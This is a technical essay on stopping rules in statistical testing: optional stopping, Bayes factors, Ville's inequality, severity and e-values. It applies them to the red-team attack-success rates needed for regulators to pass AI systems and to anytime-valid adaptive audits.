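For one important kind of null result, two different stopping rules give the same probability. Suppose a team planned to stop at its first success but used its full budget of n attempts without one. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. A team that had planned exactly n attempts regardless of the results would get the same record with the same probability. The likelihoods are identical, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion in both cases.

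A frequentist also reaches the same conclusion under either plan. A completely clean run is the most extreme result in the direction of a low success rate, so no other result contributes to the p-value, which is again (1 − p)^n. The rule of three therefore holds under both plans, and a reader who knows that the team used its full budget does not need to ask which plan it had.

The agreement ends once there is a success. Suppose the team has a budget of 12 attempts and its only success comes on the last one. If it planned 12 attempts regardless, the p-value against a success rate of at least 1/2 is the probability of at most one success, which is 13/4,096, or 0.0032. If it planned to stop at the first success, the p-value is the probability that the first 11 attempts all fail, which is 1/2,048, or 0.0005. A Bayesian with a fixed prior would still draw the same conclusion from both records.

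Stopping at the first success also raises the measured success rate on average. Berger and Wolpert consider a plan that stops at the first success or after two attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the measured rate is 100% with probability p, when the first attempt succeeds, and 50% with probability p(1 − p), when only the second does. The average measured rate is therefore p + p(1 − p)/2, which is 14.5% for a true rate of 10%. A frequentist would normally correct this bias, but Berger and Wolpert doubt that it matters once the record is known.

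Bayesians and frequentists also differ over a clean record when the team might have stopped at a different point. Suppose a team stops if its first n attempts all fail, but would have continued after an early success until enough failures had diluted the success rate. For a Bayesian, the likelihood of the clean record is still (1 − p)^n. A frequentist must also count the longer records that the team would have presented as reassuring, so the probability that this procedure passes an unsafe system is greater than (1 − p)^n, even when the reported run is clean.

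## Looking at the results before deciding when to stop

Optional stopping, or deciding whether to continue a test after looking at the results so far, can make the test pass more unsafe systems. Suppose a regulator considers an attack success rate of 1% unacceptable and passes any system that goes 299 attempts without a successful attack. As calculated earlier, a system whose true rate is 1% passes this test 5% of the time.

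Now suppose the red team has one success in its 299 attempts. The developer believes it was a fluke and asks for an extension to 473 attempts, with a pass if there is no second success. This sounds fair, because a test planned from the start with 473 attempts and one success allowed would also pass a 1% system 5% of the time. But the extension gives the system two ways to pass. It can survive all 299 attempts, which has probability 0.99^299, or 0.0495. Or it can have exactly one success in the first 299 attempts and none in the next 174, which has probability

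299 × 0.01 × 0.99^298 × 0.99^174 = 0.0260.

In total, a 1% system passes 7.6% of the time, about one and a half times the 5% the regulator intended. The increase comes from systems that happen to have no successes in the first 299 attempts. The extension rule passes them at that point, but the planned test of 473 attempts would continue for another 174, in which a 1% system has two or more successes about half the time. More extensions raise the pass rate further. If two successes lead to another extension, to 628 attempts with no third success allowed, a 1% system passes 9.3% of the time, although a planned test of that size would again hold the rate at 5%.

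Suppose the final record is one success in 473 attempts. The likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p)^472 whether the team planned 473 attempts or extended the test. A Bayesian therefore concludes in both cases that the record is about seven times as probable from a system with a 0.1% success rate as from one with a 1% rate. A frequentist reports a p-value of 0.050 for the planned test and 0.076 for the extended one, and objects that the Bayesian summary omits whether the test was extended, which the regulator needs to know.

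### Repeated looks

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop as soon as one treatment is clearly better. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly false positives accumulate when researchers repeatedly test growing data. If there is no effect and each test uses a nominal 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% after five equally spaced looks and 19% after ten. The chance would be higher with five or ten separate experiments, at 23% and 40%, because they would not reuse earlier data as repeated looks do.

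Researchers can correct for this if they plan the looks in advance. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a significance threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The red team could do something similar by running 350 attempts first and extending to a total of 514 if exactly one succeeds. A system on which 1% of attempts succeed would then pass just under 5% of the time.

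A researcher who repeatedly tests a true hypothesis at a fixed nominal level, such as 5%, is certain to reject it eventually if the number of looks has no limit. To see why, suppose that each new batch of data is a hundred times as large as all the earlier data together. The result at each look then depends almost entirely on the newest batch, so the looks are nearly independent, and each has about a 5% chance of being significant. The chance that none of K looks is significant is about 0.95^K, which approaches zero as K grows. Adding looks at other times cannot delay the first significant result.

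The same happens to a system with a success rate of exactly 1% if the developer can always get another extension on the terms above, but certainty may take a very long time. With batches that grow a hundredfold, the chance of a false rejection reaches 50% only after 14 looks, when the sample is about 10^26 times its original size. The practical problem is the smaller increase in false rejections from a few looks. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) cites Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's well-known simulation of psychology experiments. The simulated researchers collected 20 observations per group and added ten more if the result was not significant. The extra look raised the false-positive rate by about half, much as the red team's single extension did.

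### Severity and reliability

Error rates describe a procedure over many uses. Mayo, the philosopher who disputed Birnbaum's proof, has the most developed explanation of why they should matter to someone who has one record and wants to know what it shows. Mayo (2000) argues that accounts of evidence based on a logical relation between data and hypothesis leave no place for error probabilities, even though scientists regularly appeal to them. On her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

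Suppose a system succeeds once in 473 attempts, and the claim is that its success rate is below 1%. In the planned test, a system with a 1% success rate would have succeeded more than once 95% of the time, so the claim passes with severity 0.95. With the single extension, the severity is 0.924. With unlimited extensions it is zero, because even a system at exactly 1% was bound to pass eventually. Severity describes how well the test, including its stopping rule, could have exposed the claim if it were false. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

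Critics reply that this makes the evidence depend on what a researcher might have done. Berger and Wolpert imagine someone who obtains a significant result in a planned experiment but would have continued after a disappointing one. They suggest that a frequentist should then count all the later chances of success, and perhaps even the probability of winning a grant to pay for them. Mayo (2025) calls this "crazy" in her post *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (questionable research practices). She says that if a researcher planned and made 100 observations and obtained a p-value of 0.02, it remains 0.02, whatever the researcher might have been tempted to do after a worse result. A reader of the post objected that a p-value always requires an assumption about what would have happened with other data.

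The red-team example suggests that both are partly right. Suppose all 299 of a team's attempts fail, but the developer would have asked for an extension if one had succeeded. If the regulator would have granted the extension, a system that can be broken on 1% of attempts had a 7.6% chance of passing. If the rules would have blocked the extension, the chance was still 5%.

Backe (1999) argues in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments* that the stopping rule affects an experiment's reliability. Backe defines reliability as how well the proposed procedure can be expected, before the experiment, to discriminate between hypotheses. Bayesians can accept this role for the stopping rule even if it has no place in the analysis of the results. Backe concludes that Bayesians and frequentists should both refuse to run some experiments with optional stopping.

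Fletcher objects that this advice comes too late for a reader whose data come from an experiment that should not have been run. He therefore argues that reliability should affect the evidence itself. He proposes two standards for any measure of evidence. First, an experiment should not have too high a chance of supporting a false hypothesis or counting against a true one. Second, two experiments should not give equal support if their reliability differs too much.

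In his example, either 50% or 60% of a population of fruit flies have white eyes. A researcher catches flies one at a time and stops when the likelihoods favor 60%, or after seven flies. If the true figure is 50%, the researcher ends up with evidence for 60% about 73% of the time. If the researcher had planned to catch one fly, or exactly seven, the chance would have been 50%. Yet under the stopping rule principle, a given record is the same evidence whichever plan produced it.

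Fletcher acknowledges that his standards conflict with conditionality, one of the premises of Birnbaum's theorem. He also doesn't give general numerical values for them, since he thinks the acceptable level of unreliability depends on the experiment and on what is at stake.

### A limit on misleading evidence

Bayesians can answer that a persistent researcher is certain to obtain a p-value below 0.05 but may never obtain strong evidence. They measure evidence with the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio. When a hypothesis allows several values, its likelihood is averaged over those values, weighted by a prior. If the hypothesis under test is true and simple, meaning it assigns a definite probability to every record, the chance of ever seeing a Bayes factor of k or more against it is at most 1/k. This result is a form of Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published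 in 1939.

The proof is short when each attempt has finitely many possible results. Let P(x) be the probability of a record x under the true hypothesis and Q(x) its probability under the alternative, averaged over the prior if necessary. The Bayes factor against the true hypothesis is Q(x)/P(x).

1. Collect every record at which the Bayes factor reaches k for the first time. For each of them Q(x)/P(x) is at least k, so P(x) is at most Q(x)/k.
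2. No record in this collection is the beginning of another, because the Bayes factor can reach k for the first time only once. The records therefore exclude each other, and their probabilities add up.
3. The sum of P(x) over the collection is the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches k if the hypothesis is true. By step 1, it is at most 1/k times the sum of Q(x).
4. The sum of Q(x) is at most 1, because Q is a probability distribution. The chance is therefore at most 1/k.

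This argument doesn't depend on the stopping rule, so the limit holds however often the researcher looks. Suppose the regulator passes a system as soon as the record is 20 times as probable at a success rate of 0.1% as at 1%. This requires 332 attempts if none succeed, 587 if one does, or 842 if two do. Even if the developer can keep asking for extensions forever, a system with a true success rate of 1% will pass at most 5% of the time.

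This rule stays reliable because each success divides the likelihood ratio by ten, and the team needs about 255 more failed attempts to make up for it. Under the earlier scheme, the first success required 174 extra attempts and the next required 155. That number keeps falling toward 100, which is the average number of attempts a 1% system takes to produce a success. Under that scheme, a lucky stretch could therefore always bring such a system to the stopping threshold.

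A Bayes factor can also favor no effect when the p-value is significant. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, give the formula for a simple case. The data are normally distributed with variance 1, and the test compares a mean of zero with a mean drawn from a standard normal prior. Suppose a researcher stops when the sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which makes the p-value 0.05. After ten observations, the Bayes factor is 1.7 in favor of an effect. With the same p-value after 100 observations, it is 1.5 in favor of no effect. After 10,000, it is about 15 in favor of no effect, which is good evidence for the hypothesis the researcher was trying to reject.

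In Fletcher's fruit fly example, the researcher often obtains evidence for the false hypothesis, but the likelihood ratio in its favor is never more than 1.2. Ville's inequality allows misleading evidence that weak up to 83% of the time. Anyone who treats a ratio of 1.2 as a finding will often be wrong, largely because the threshold is too low.

*Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996), which Fletcher discusses, asks when a Bayesian could design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. With ordinary priors, this is impossible. Before an experiment, the average of the possible posterior probabilities, each weighted by its chance of occurring, equals the prior probability, so if some results raise the probability, others must lower it. A reader who gives a system a 10% probability of being safe should expect at most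 a one in nine chance that this probability ever reaches 90%, whatever the stopping rule. If the system is unsafe, the chance is at most about 1.2%, averaged over the unsafe systems that the reader considers possible.

### Priors that weaken the guarantee

The exceptions involve priors that violate countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Kadane and his colleagues found that foregone conclusions become possible when a prior satisfies the rule only for finite lists.

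A similar difficulty arises with improper priors, whose total weight is infinite. A common one gives equal weight to every possible value of a mean, from minus infinity to plus infinity. Step 4 of the proof then fails because the sum of Q(x) no longer has to be at most 1. The statistician Peter Armitage pointed out a consequence in 1962, which Mayo's post repeats. With this flat prior, the Bayesian's 95% interval for the mean is the same as the frequentist's, so a researcher who keeps collecting data until the interval excludes zero is certain to succeed, even if the true mean is zero.

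A proper prior isn't enough to prevent this. If the prior is smooth and gives no separate probability to a mean of exactly zero, a large sample will outweigh it, and the interval will eventually exclude zero. This doesn't contradict Kadane and his colleagues, because under such a prior the true mean has no chance of being exactly zero. The protection comes from treating zero as a separate hypothesis and computing a Bayes factor for it.

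Default priors, which statisticians choose by convention rather than from knowledge of the subject, raise a different problem. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is harmless for Bayesians, using simulations that de Heide and Grünwald repeat. Half of the simulated experiments had no effect, and the other half had an effect drawn from the prior. Each experiment continued until the posterior odds reached ten to one in either direction, or until it had 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with odds of, for example, 3.5 to one for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other.

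De Heide and Grünwald then held the effect fixed instead of drawing it from the prior. In their example, a new fertilizer raises the average height of wheat from 1 meter to 1.3 meters. The posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping. When experiments stopped early, the odds were too high on average. Rouder's result depends on effects varying as the prior describes. The default prior in this test describes fertilizers poorly, since it gives a probability of more than one in twenty to a fertilizer that makes corn grow six meters taller.

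Averaging over a prior can hide a serious error in red-teaming even without optional stopping. Suppose a reader counts every success rate from 1% to 100% as unsafe and considers them all equally probable. After only 17 failed attempts, the odds favoring a rate of 0.1% over an unsafe rate increase by a factor of 21. This calculation is correct on average, because only 4.7% of systems spread evenly over the unsafe range would survive 17 attempts. But a system with a 1% rate would survive them 84% of the time. If most unsafe systems submitted for testing have rates just above 1%, a reader who relies on these odds will accept most of them.

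Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because "unsafe" here is not a simple hypothesis. A regulator can restore the guarantee by testing against the unsafe system that is hardest to detect, which has a rate of exactly 1%, as in the rule that required 332 clean attempts. Systems with higher rates are even less likely to pass that test.

Some default priors also change with the design of the experiment, as the Jeffreys priors for the two 12-attempt plans did. De Heide and Grünwald regard these as the most serious cases. If a prior depends on the planned sample size, a researcher who has not chosen one does not know which prior to use. If it depends on the stopping rule, it may be proper under one rule and improper under another. The Jeffreys prior for an experiment that stops after a fixed number of successes is improper, meaning that it is not a probability distribution, so nobody can draw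 success rates from it to run Rouder's simulation. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only Bayesians whose priors closely represent their actual beliefs can fully ignore optional stopping.

The model of the data matters as well as the prior. Gelman, in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, says that a Bayesian can ignore a data-dependent stopping rule only if the model allows for changes over time. Red teams often improve with practice. If a team stops after a long initial run of failed attacks, it has mostly measured how its members attacked before they knew the system well. A model with a constant success rate will treat those early attempts as typical of later ones.

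### Can the stopping rule enter the Bayesian measure?

In 2003 the philosopher Daniel Steel questioned the usual Bayesian assumption that uninformative stopping rules don't affect how strongly data support a hypothesis. The posterior probability is the same under every such rule, but judging the strength of support also requires choosing a measure of confirmation. According to Fletcher's account of Steel's point, measures that use only the prior and posterior probabilities cannot depend on the stopping rule when the experiments compare the same hypotheses, but other measures can.

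One of these, from Rudolf Carnap, is the probability that the hypothesis and the data are both true, minus the product of their separate probabilities. For the earlier record of three successes in 12 attempts, with success rates of 1/4 and 1/2 equally probable beforehand, the support for 1/4 is 0.051 if the team planned 12 attempts and 0.013 if it planned to stop at the third success. The support is higher under the fixed plan because the successes can fall in four times as many orders, which makes a count of three more probable.

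This is a weak basis for claiming that stopping rules matter. If the report lists the 12 results in order instead of giving only the number of successes, it contains more information, yet the measure is 0.00023 under both plans and the stopping rule makes no difference. *Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024) finds that uninformative stopping rules sometimes affect three of the six measures it examines, including Carnap's, and never affect the other three, which it argues are better. Steel's own later work is more permissive. *Bayesian confirmation theory and the likelihood principle* (Steel, 2007) separates two claims that are both called the likelihood principle and finds a compelling Bayesian argument for only one of them. It concludes that Bayesians may use more than one measure of confirmation, within limits.

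### Evidence and testing policy

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what a particular record shows from which tests a regulator should accept. The table compares four tests for a system with an unacceptable success rate of 1% and one with an acceptable rate of 0.1%. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a reader who learns only that the system passed.

| Test | 1% system passes | 0.1% system passes | Shift in the odds toward 0.1% from the word "passed" |
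|---|---|---|---|
| 299 attempts, no success allowed | 5.0% | 74% | 15 times |
| 473 attempts, one success allowed | 5.0% | 92% | 18 times |
| 299 attempts, extended to 473 after one success | 7.6% | 93% | 12 times |
| 350 attempts, extended to 514 after one success | 5.0% | 91% | 18 times |

A Bayesian who learns only that a system passed needs the stopping rule as much as a frequentist does, because the rule determines which records count as a pass. The rule is unnecessary if the Bayesian sees the complete record. A clean run of 299 attempts shifts the odds by a factor of 15 in either of the tests that could produce it, and one success in 473 attempts shifts them by a factor of seven. The complete record is therefore more useful to a Bayesian than the verdict, provided that nothing has been left out, including earlier runs.

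A regulator choosing a test in advance has to consider all the results that might occur. Backe's argument applies at this stage, and Bayesians also have their own reason to care about stopping rules here. Suppose a regulator expects 1,000 unsafe systems and 1,000 acceptable ones. Compared with the planned test of 473 attempts, the extension from 299 to 473 would pass about 26 more unsafe systems and wrongly fail about 10 fewer acceptable ones. A Bayesian regulator would reject the extension unless delaying an acceptable system were at least 2.6 times as bad as releasing an unsafe one.

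Extensions can still be worthwhile. If a single successful attack always meant rejection, the 299-attempt test would reject about a quarter of the acceptable systems. The test with 350 attempts and a planned extension to 514 rejects fewer than a tenth of them, without passing more unsafe systems, and it often finishes sooner than a fixed test of 473 attempts. But the regulator has to prevent extensions that nobody included when calculating the error rate.

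A test's error rate under one assumed truth is not enough to show which test is best. In the comments on Gelman's post, one participant reported simulations with no true effect, in which optional stopping greatly increased a Bayesian's errors. Another, Carlos Ungil, replied that a researcher who collected no data and always announced "no effect" would make no errors in those simulations. Regulators face the same problem, since a test that fails every system never passes an unsafe one. They need to look at the pass rates in both columns of the table, and at pass rates for success rates between and beyond the two it lists.

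A regulator can require a limit on wrong approvals whichever theory of evidence is correct. The limit also protects against a mistaken prior, because the chance of passing a system with a success rate of exactly 1% does not depend on how common such systems are. But meeting the limit does not settle what to believe about a particular system. In planned tests, one success in 473 attempts and no successes in 299 both meet the 5% standard, yet the second result is about twice as strong as evidence for a success rate of 0.1% over one of 1%.

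## Tests that stay valid whenever the search stops

The planned tests in the last section keep their error rates only if the team follows the plan, and a red team often can't say in advance how long it will search. E-values don't require such a plan. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The term dates from about 2020, though the mathematics is much older. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistics, ranks e-values and related methods as the period's most technically novel development.

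### Betting against a hypothesis

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains e-values as a bettor's winnings. Suppose the hypothesis is that attacks succeed at least 1% of the time. A bettor who doubts this starts with $1 and, before each attempt, stakes all the money on the result. The only restriction is that if the hypothesis is true, each dollar staked must return at most a dollar on average. In that case the bettor can get rich only by luck, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

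The boldest bet is that the success rate is zero. Each dollar becomes 1/0.99, or about $1.01, if the attempt fails, and nothing if it succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, the average return is 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 299 failed attempts in a row, $1 has grown to $20.19, but a single success at any point loses everything, and later failures can't win it back. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, prefer bets that avoid this risk.

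A more cautious bettor bets on a rate of 0.1%. Each dollar then pays the probability of the result at 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%. That is 0.999/0.99, or about $1.009, after a failed attempt, and 0.001/0.01, or 10 cents, after a success. The average return at a rate of 1% is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1.

If the true rate is 2%, the average return falls to 0.991, and higher rates lower it further. The bet is therefore valid against every rate of 1% or more.

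The bettor's money is now the likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1%, so reaching $20 is the same as passing the regulator's likelihood-ratio test in the last section. Reaching $20 takes 332 clean attempts, plus about 255 more for each success. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) uses the same kind of betting to test whether an AI model's average risk is below a chosen limit.

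A bettor can also split the dollar, putting 50 cents on a rate of zero and 50 cents on a rate of 0.1%. A clean run then reaches $20 after 313 attempts, while a run with one early success reaches it after 664. The bettor can also change the bet after every attempt based on the results, as long as each bet is in place before the next attempt begins.

### Why the bettor can stop at any time

The error rate follows from three steps.

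1. If the hypothesis is true, every bet returns at most its stake on average, whatever the earlier results were.
2. Stopping is the same as refusing all later bets, which leaves the money unchanged. A stopping rule is thus only another way of choosing among bets that do not favor the bettor, and the expected winnings when the bettor stops are still at most $1.
3. The winnings are never negative. If the bettor finished with $20 or more in over 5% of games, those games alone would raise the average above $1. The chance of finishing with $20 is therefore at most 5%.

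One possible rule is to stop on first reaching $20, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is also at most 5%, as Ville's inequality implies.

The second step assumes that the decision to stop uses only the results so far. A team would violate this assumption if it could see that its next attack was going to work and quit before recording it. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) points out that the guarantee still holds if outside circumstances unrelated to the results end the experiment, and even if the analyst does not know the stopping rule.

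Betting also explains why the developer's extension from 299 to 473 attempts raised the error rate. A planned test is a single bet that pays $20 if the system passes and nothing otherwise. If a 1% system passes 5% of the time, that bet is worth $1, which is a fair price. But a team that can claim a pass from either test collects $20 in 7.6% of cases, an average of about $1.51 for a $1 stake. Chugg and colleagues warn more generally that a series of e-values, each valid for a fixed amount of data, is not valid if the analyst may pick the largest. A series that stays valid under every stopping rule is called an e-process, and the running totals of the two bettors above are examples.

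Ramdas and Wang compare a p-value to choosing the best bet in hindsight. The planned test with one success in 473 attempts gives a p-value of 0.05, which corresponds to a $20 payout, but the team could have collected it only by choosing that exact bet beforehand. The bettor who bet on a 0.1% success rate holds $7.16 after the same record.

### The price of flexibility

A test that can stop at any time needs extra attempts. With one success, the bettor on 0.1% needs 587 attempts to reach $20, 24% more than the 473 the planned test needs. The table shows how often systems pass if the team bets on 0.1% and gives up at a given point.

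| Test | 1% system passes | 0.1% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Betting, at most 332 attempts | 3.6% | 72% |
| Betting, at most 587 attempts | 4.5% | 90% |
| Betting, at most 842 attempts | 4.8% | 96% |
| Betting, no limit | just under 5% | 100% |
| Planned test, 473 attempts with one success allowed | 5.0% | 92% |

A team that can make only 473 attempts should choose the planned test, because the betting test would pass just 72% of the acceptable systems within that limit. To pass more of them than the planned test does, the team must be prepared to make 842 attempts, though it will seldom need that many. A system passes after 332 attempts if none of them succeeds, and a system with a 0.1% success rate takes about 446 on average when there is no limit.

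In other problems the savings are much larger. Ramdas and Wang test whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% limit on each kind of error. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. A sequential test that stops when either hypothesis is 20 times as well supported as the other needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

The comparison also depends on whether a fixed plan is realistic. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) acknowledges that methods valid at any stopping time generally do worse than methods for a fixed sample. But in its simulations of optional stopping, common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% had actual error rates of up to 15%.

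Another advantage is that a second team can continue betting with the first team's money. If one team stops at $5 and another, encouraged by this, makes new attempts that turn $1 into $4, multiplying the results gives combined evidence of $20. This is valid only if each team's bets are fair given everything that came before. When the results of two campaigns may depend on each other in unknown ways, Chugg and colleagues suggest the safer rule of averaging the e-values, which here gives only $4.50.

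### Testing the system and the auditor together

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply betting to audits in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing the earlier results. Such audits often use only 10 to 50 cases. They can't estimate a system's average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases, so the researchers ask what else these audits can establish.

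It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. It then tests two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the audit has found evidence of one.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations and keep choosing cases from failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

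Both hypotheses can be false, since a system may have a failure mode that a poor auditor never finds. The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which exactly one of them is true as the budget grows without limit. The auditor must be strong enough that, whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it selects eventually have average scores below the threshold. This is sufficient because the auditor can't settle on failing groups unless a failure mode exists.

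The result therefore depends almost entirely on the condition. Zhou and colleagues argue that many strategies meet it, including random sampling combined with a model that learns where the system scores badly. But the condition concerns what happens eventually, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether an auditor with 40 observations is strong enough.

A second theorem shows that a test can fail a system early but can't reliably pass it early. Before observation m, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have the same record as one who never will. Any test that limits false passes to 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of correctly passing a system before observation m. Once the budget is used, a new bettor starts with $1, bets against the auditor's hypothesis, and gains money when the system continues to score well.

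A third theorem is that running both tests with a threshold of $20 keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting either hypothesis at 5% or less. No correction for running two tests is needed, because the two hypotheses can't both be true.

Zhou and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, all with a 5% error limit, a minimum group size of 5% of inputs and a main budget of 40 observations.

| | Science questions | Clinical notes | Bird images |
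|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 448 multiple-choice questions | 81 notes, each scored in 28 categories | 11,788 images of 200 species |
| Right and wrong answers | Simulated | Compared with human labels | Simulated |
| Accuracy threshold | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Maximum observations | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 40 | 40 |

In the first experiment, the simulated system was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics. In chemistry, it was 92–96% accurate in the version without a failure mode, and 25–40%, 50–75% and 60–77% accurate in the three versions with one. The main auditor was a program that learned from each answer where the system was weak. The researchers compared it with auditors that sampled evenly across known groups, followed a model trained beforehand, or already knew where the failure was. They also tried four ways of betting, which combined two choices. The bettor either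 assumed a fixed accuracy for the failing group or estimated it from earlier answers, and either started betting at once or divided the dollar among many possible starting points.

No method reported a failure mode in the sound system. With 100 repetitions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on each method's false alarm rate. Among the tests with the learning auditor, the one that estimated the accuracy and divided its starting stake detected failures best, which makes sense because the auditor needs time to find the weak area. The auditor that knew the answer exposed the failure in as few as 15 to 25 observations.

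The two auditors with strategies fixed in advance did much worse and frequently passed systems with real failure modes. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness. The 5% limit on false passes applies to the claim that this auditor would find a failure, so a weak auditor can pass most defective systems without exceeding it.

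The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold. Apart from an auditor who knew in advance which categories were weak, the same betting method detected the problem most often and with the fewest observations. The learning auditor chose less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and frequency of selection. Raising the threshold to 85% gave similar results, as did the experiment with bird images. Changing the budget to 10 or 70 in the first experiment also made little difference to how the methods compared.

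These sample sizes are small because the failures were common. With an 85% threshold, each correct answer multiplies the money bet against the auditor's hypothesis by at most 1/0.85, so 19 correct answers in a row can be enough for a pass after the budget is used. With a 99% threshold, a pass would take at least 299 correct answers. The method lets red teams stop when they like without invalidating the test, but ruling out rare failures still takes many samples.

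### How far betting reconciles the two schools

After 332 attempts without a success, a Bayesian can say that the record is 20 times as probable at a success rate of 0.1% as at 1%. A frequentist can use the same ratio to say that a system with a rate of 1% or more had at most a 5% chance of ever producing a ratio that high. Neither needs to know why the team stopped there, provided the decision to stop depended only on the results so far.

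E-values also avoid rejecting a hypothesis that fits the data better than the alternative, as some fixed tests do. In Ramdas and Wang's coin example, the best test with 280 tosses rejects the fair coin at 154 heads, a record slightly more probable from a fair coin than from the biased one. A bettor would hold only 96 cents at that point and would need $20 to reject.

The agreement is closest when each hypothesis specifies a single rate. When a hypothesis covers many rates, a Bayesian averages over them, while an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 at every one of them. The earlier reader who treated all rates from 1% to 100% as equally probable needed only 17 clean attempts to reach a factor of 21. If the true rate were 1%, a bet that paid out this factor would return almost $18 on average for each dollar staked, so the factor is not an e-value.

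Chugg and colleagues distinguish a strict and a loose likelihood principle. Under the strict version, which Birnbaum defended, proportional likelihoods always provide the same evidence. The loose version requires only that the evidence be at most a likelihood ratio with some member of the tested hypothesis in the denominator. All e-values satisfy the loose version, but many violate the strict one.

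The loose version holds because multiplying the probability of each possible record by what a fair bet pays for it gives numbers that add up to 1. These numbers form a new probability distribution, and the payment is the likelihood ratio between this distribution and the original one. But nobody has to believe the new distribution. For the planned test that pays $20 for a pass, the new distribution describes a system that is certain to have at most one success in 473 attempts. Large winnings from such a bet are evidence against the original hypothesis, but they don't show that this alternative is true.

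Small winnings are even harder to interpret. After one success in 299 attempts, someone who bet on a rate of zero has nothing, while someone who bet on 0.1% has $1.48. The first bettor's loss rules out a rate of zero, but it isn't evidence that the rate is 1% or more. A supporter of the strict principle can object that the evidence shouldn't depend on which bet someone chose. Chugg and colleagues accept this limitation, and reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices.

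They describe e-values as fundamentally frequentist, but intermediate in the debate over Birnbaum's theorem. This seems right. Both schools can accept the same test, but a bet's validity depends on its average return over all possible results, most of which did not occur. A strict follower of the likelihood principle considers those unobserved results irrelevant.

### What betting does not fix

The winnings depend on the team's skill. If an unskilled team makes 332 attempts without a success, it has evidence that its own attacks rarely work, but a better team may still succeed within an hour.

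Adaptive campaigns make this problem harder to notice. The bets remain valid when attempts depend on one another, but they then test the hypothesis that every attempt has at least a 1% chance of success given all the earlier ones. A team that sends 332 variations of a prompt the system has already refused may well disprove this, because its later attempts had almost no chance. The $20 would be valid evidence against that hypothesis, but the system could still be easy to break with a different idea.

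The running total must also include every attempt from the beginning. Ramdas and Wang note that no method based only on the reported data remains valid if someone removes the early unfavorable results or reports only the best of several batches. A reader can interpret an e-value without knowing the stopping rule, but only if the record is complete.

Finally, the money won against one version of a system is not evidence about the next. Suppose a team makes 300 clean attempts, which bring the bettor on 0.1% to about $15. The developer then updates the system, and 32 more clean attempts bring the total to $20. The team has good evidence against the hypothesis that the rate was at least 1% throughout, but nearly all of it concerns the old version. If the update raised the rate to 1%, there would still be a 72% chance that all 32 attempts on the new version were clean. Zhou and colleagues also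 assume that the system's behavior on a given input does not change during the audit. The bettor has to start again with $1 to test the new version by itself.

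## When the reason for stopping is itself evidence

The stopping rule cancels out of a Bayesian comparison only if the decision to stop gives no information about the success rate beyond what is in the log. Red teams sometimes stop for reasons that give a lot of extra information. A tester may quit because a colleague has found an attack, or a developer may end a search because it is going too well, and in both cases the log can show no successful attacks.

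Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined the distinction in 1961. Fletcher's restatement adds one quantity, φ, to the earlier formula for the probability of a record:

P(record | p, φ) = S(p, φ) × P(x₁, …, xₙ | p)

S is still the factor for stopping, and φ is whatever else influenced the decision to stop, such as the size of the budget. The stopping rule is uninformative about p if it meets three conditions:

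1. S does not depend on p once the recorded results are given.
2. Every value of p can occur together with every value of φ.
3. If p and φ have probabilities, they are independent, so learning φ does not change anyone's beliefs about p.

A rule that violates the first condition is directly informative. A rule can also be indirectly informative, because it reveals φ and φ is evidence about p. When S depends directly on p, the comparison between two success rates a and b becomes

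posterior odds = prior odds × [S(a) / S(b)] × [P(x₁, …, xₙ | a) / P(x₁, …, xₙ | b)]

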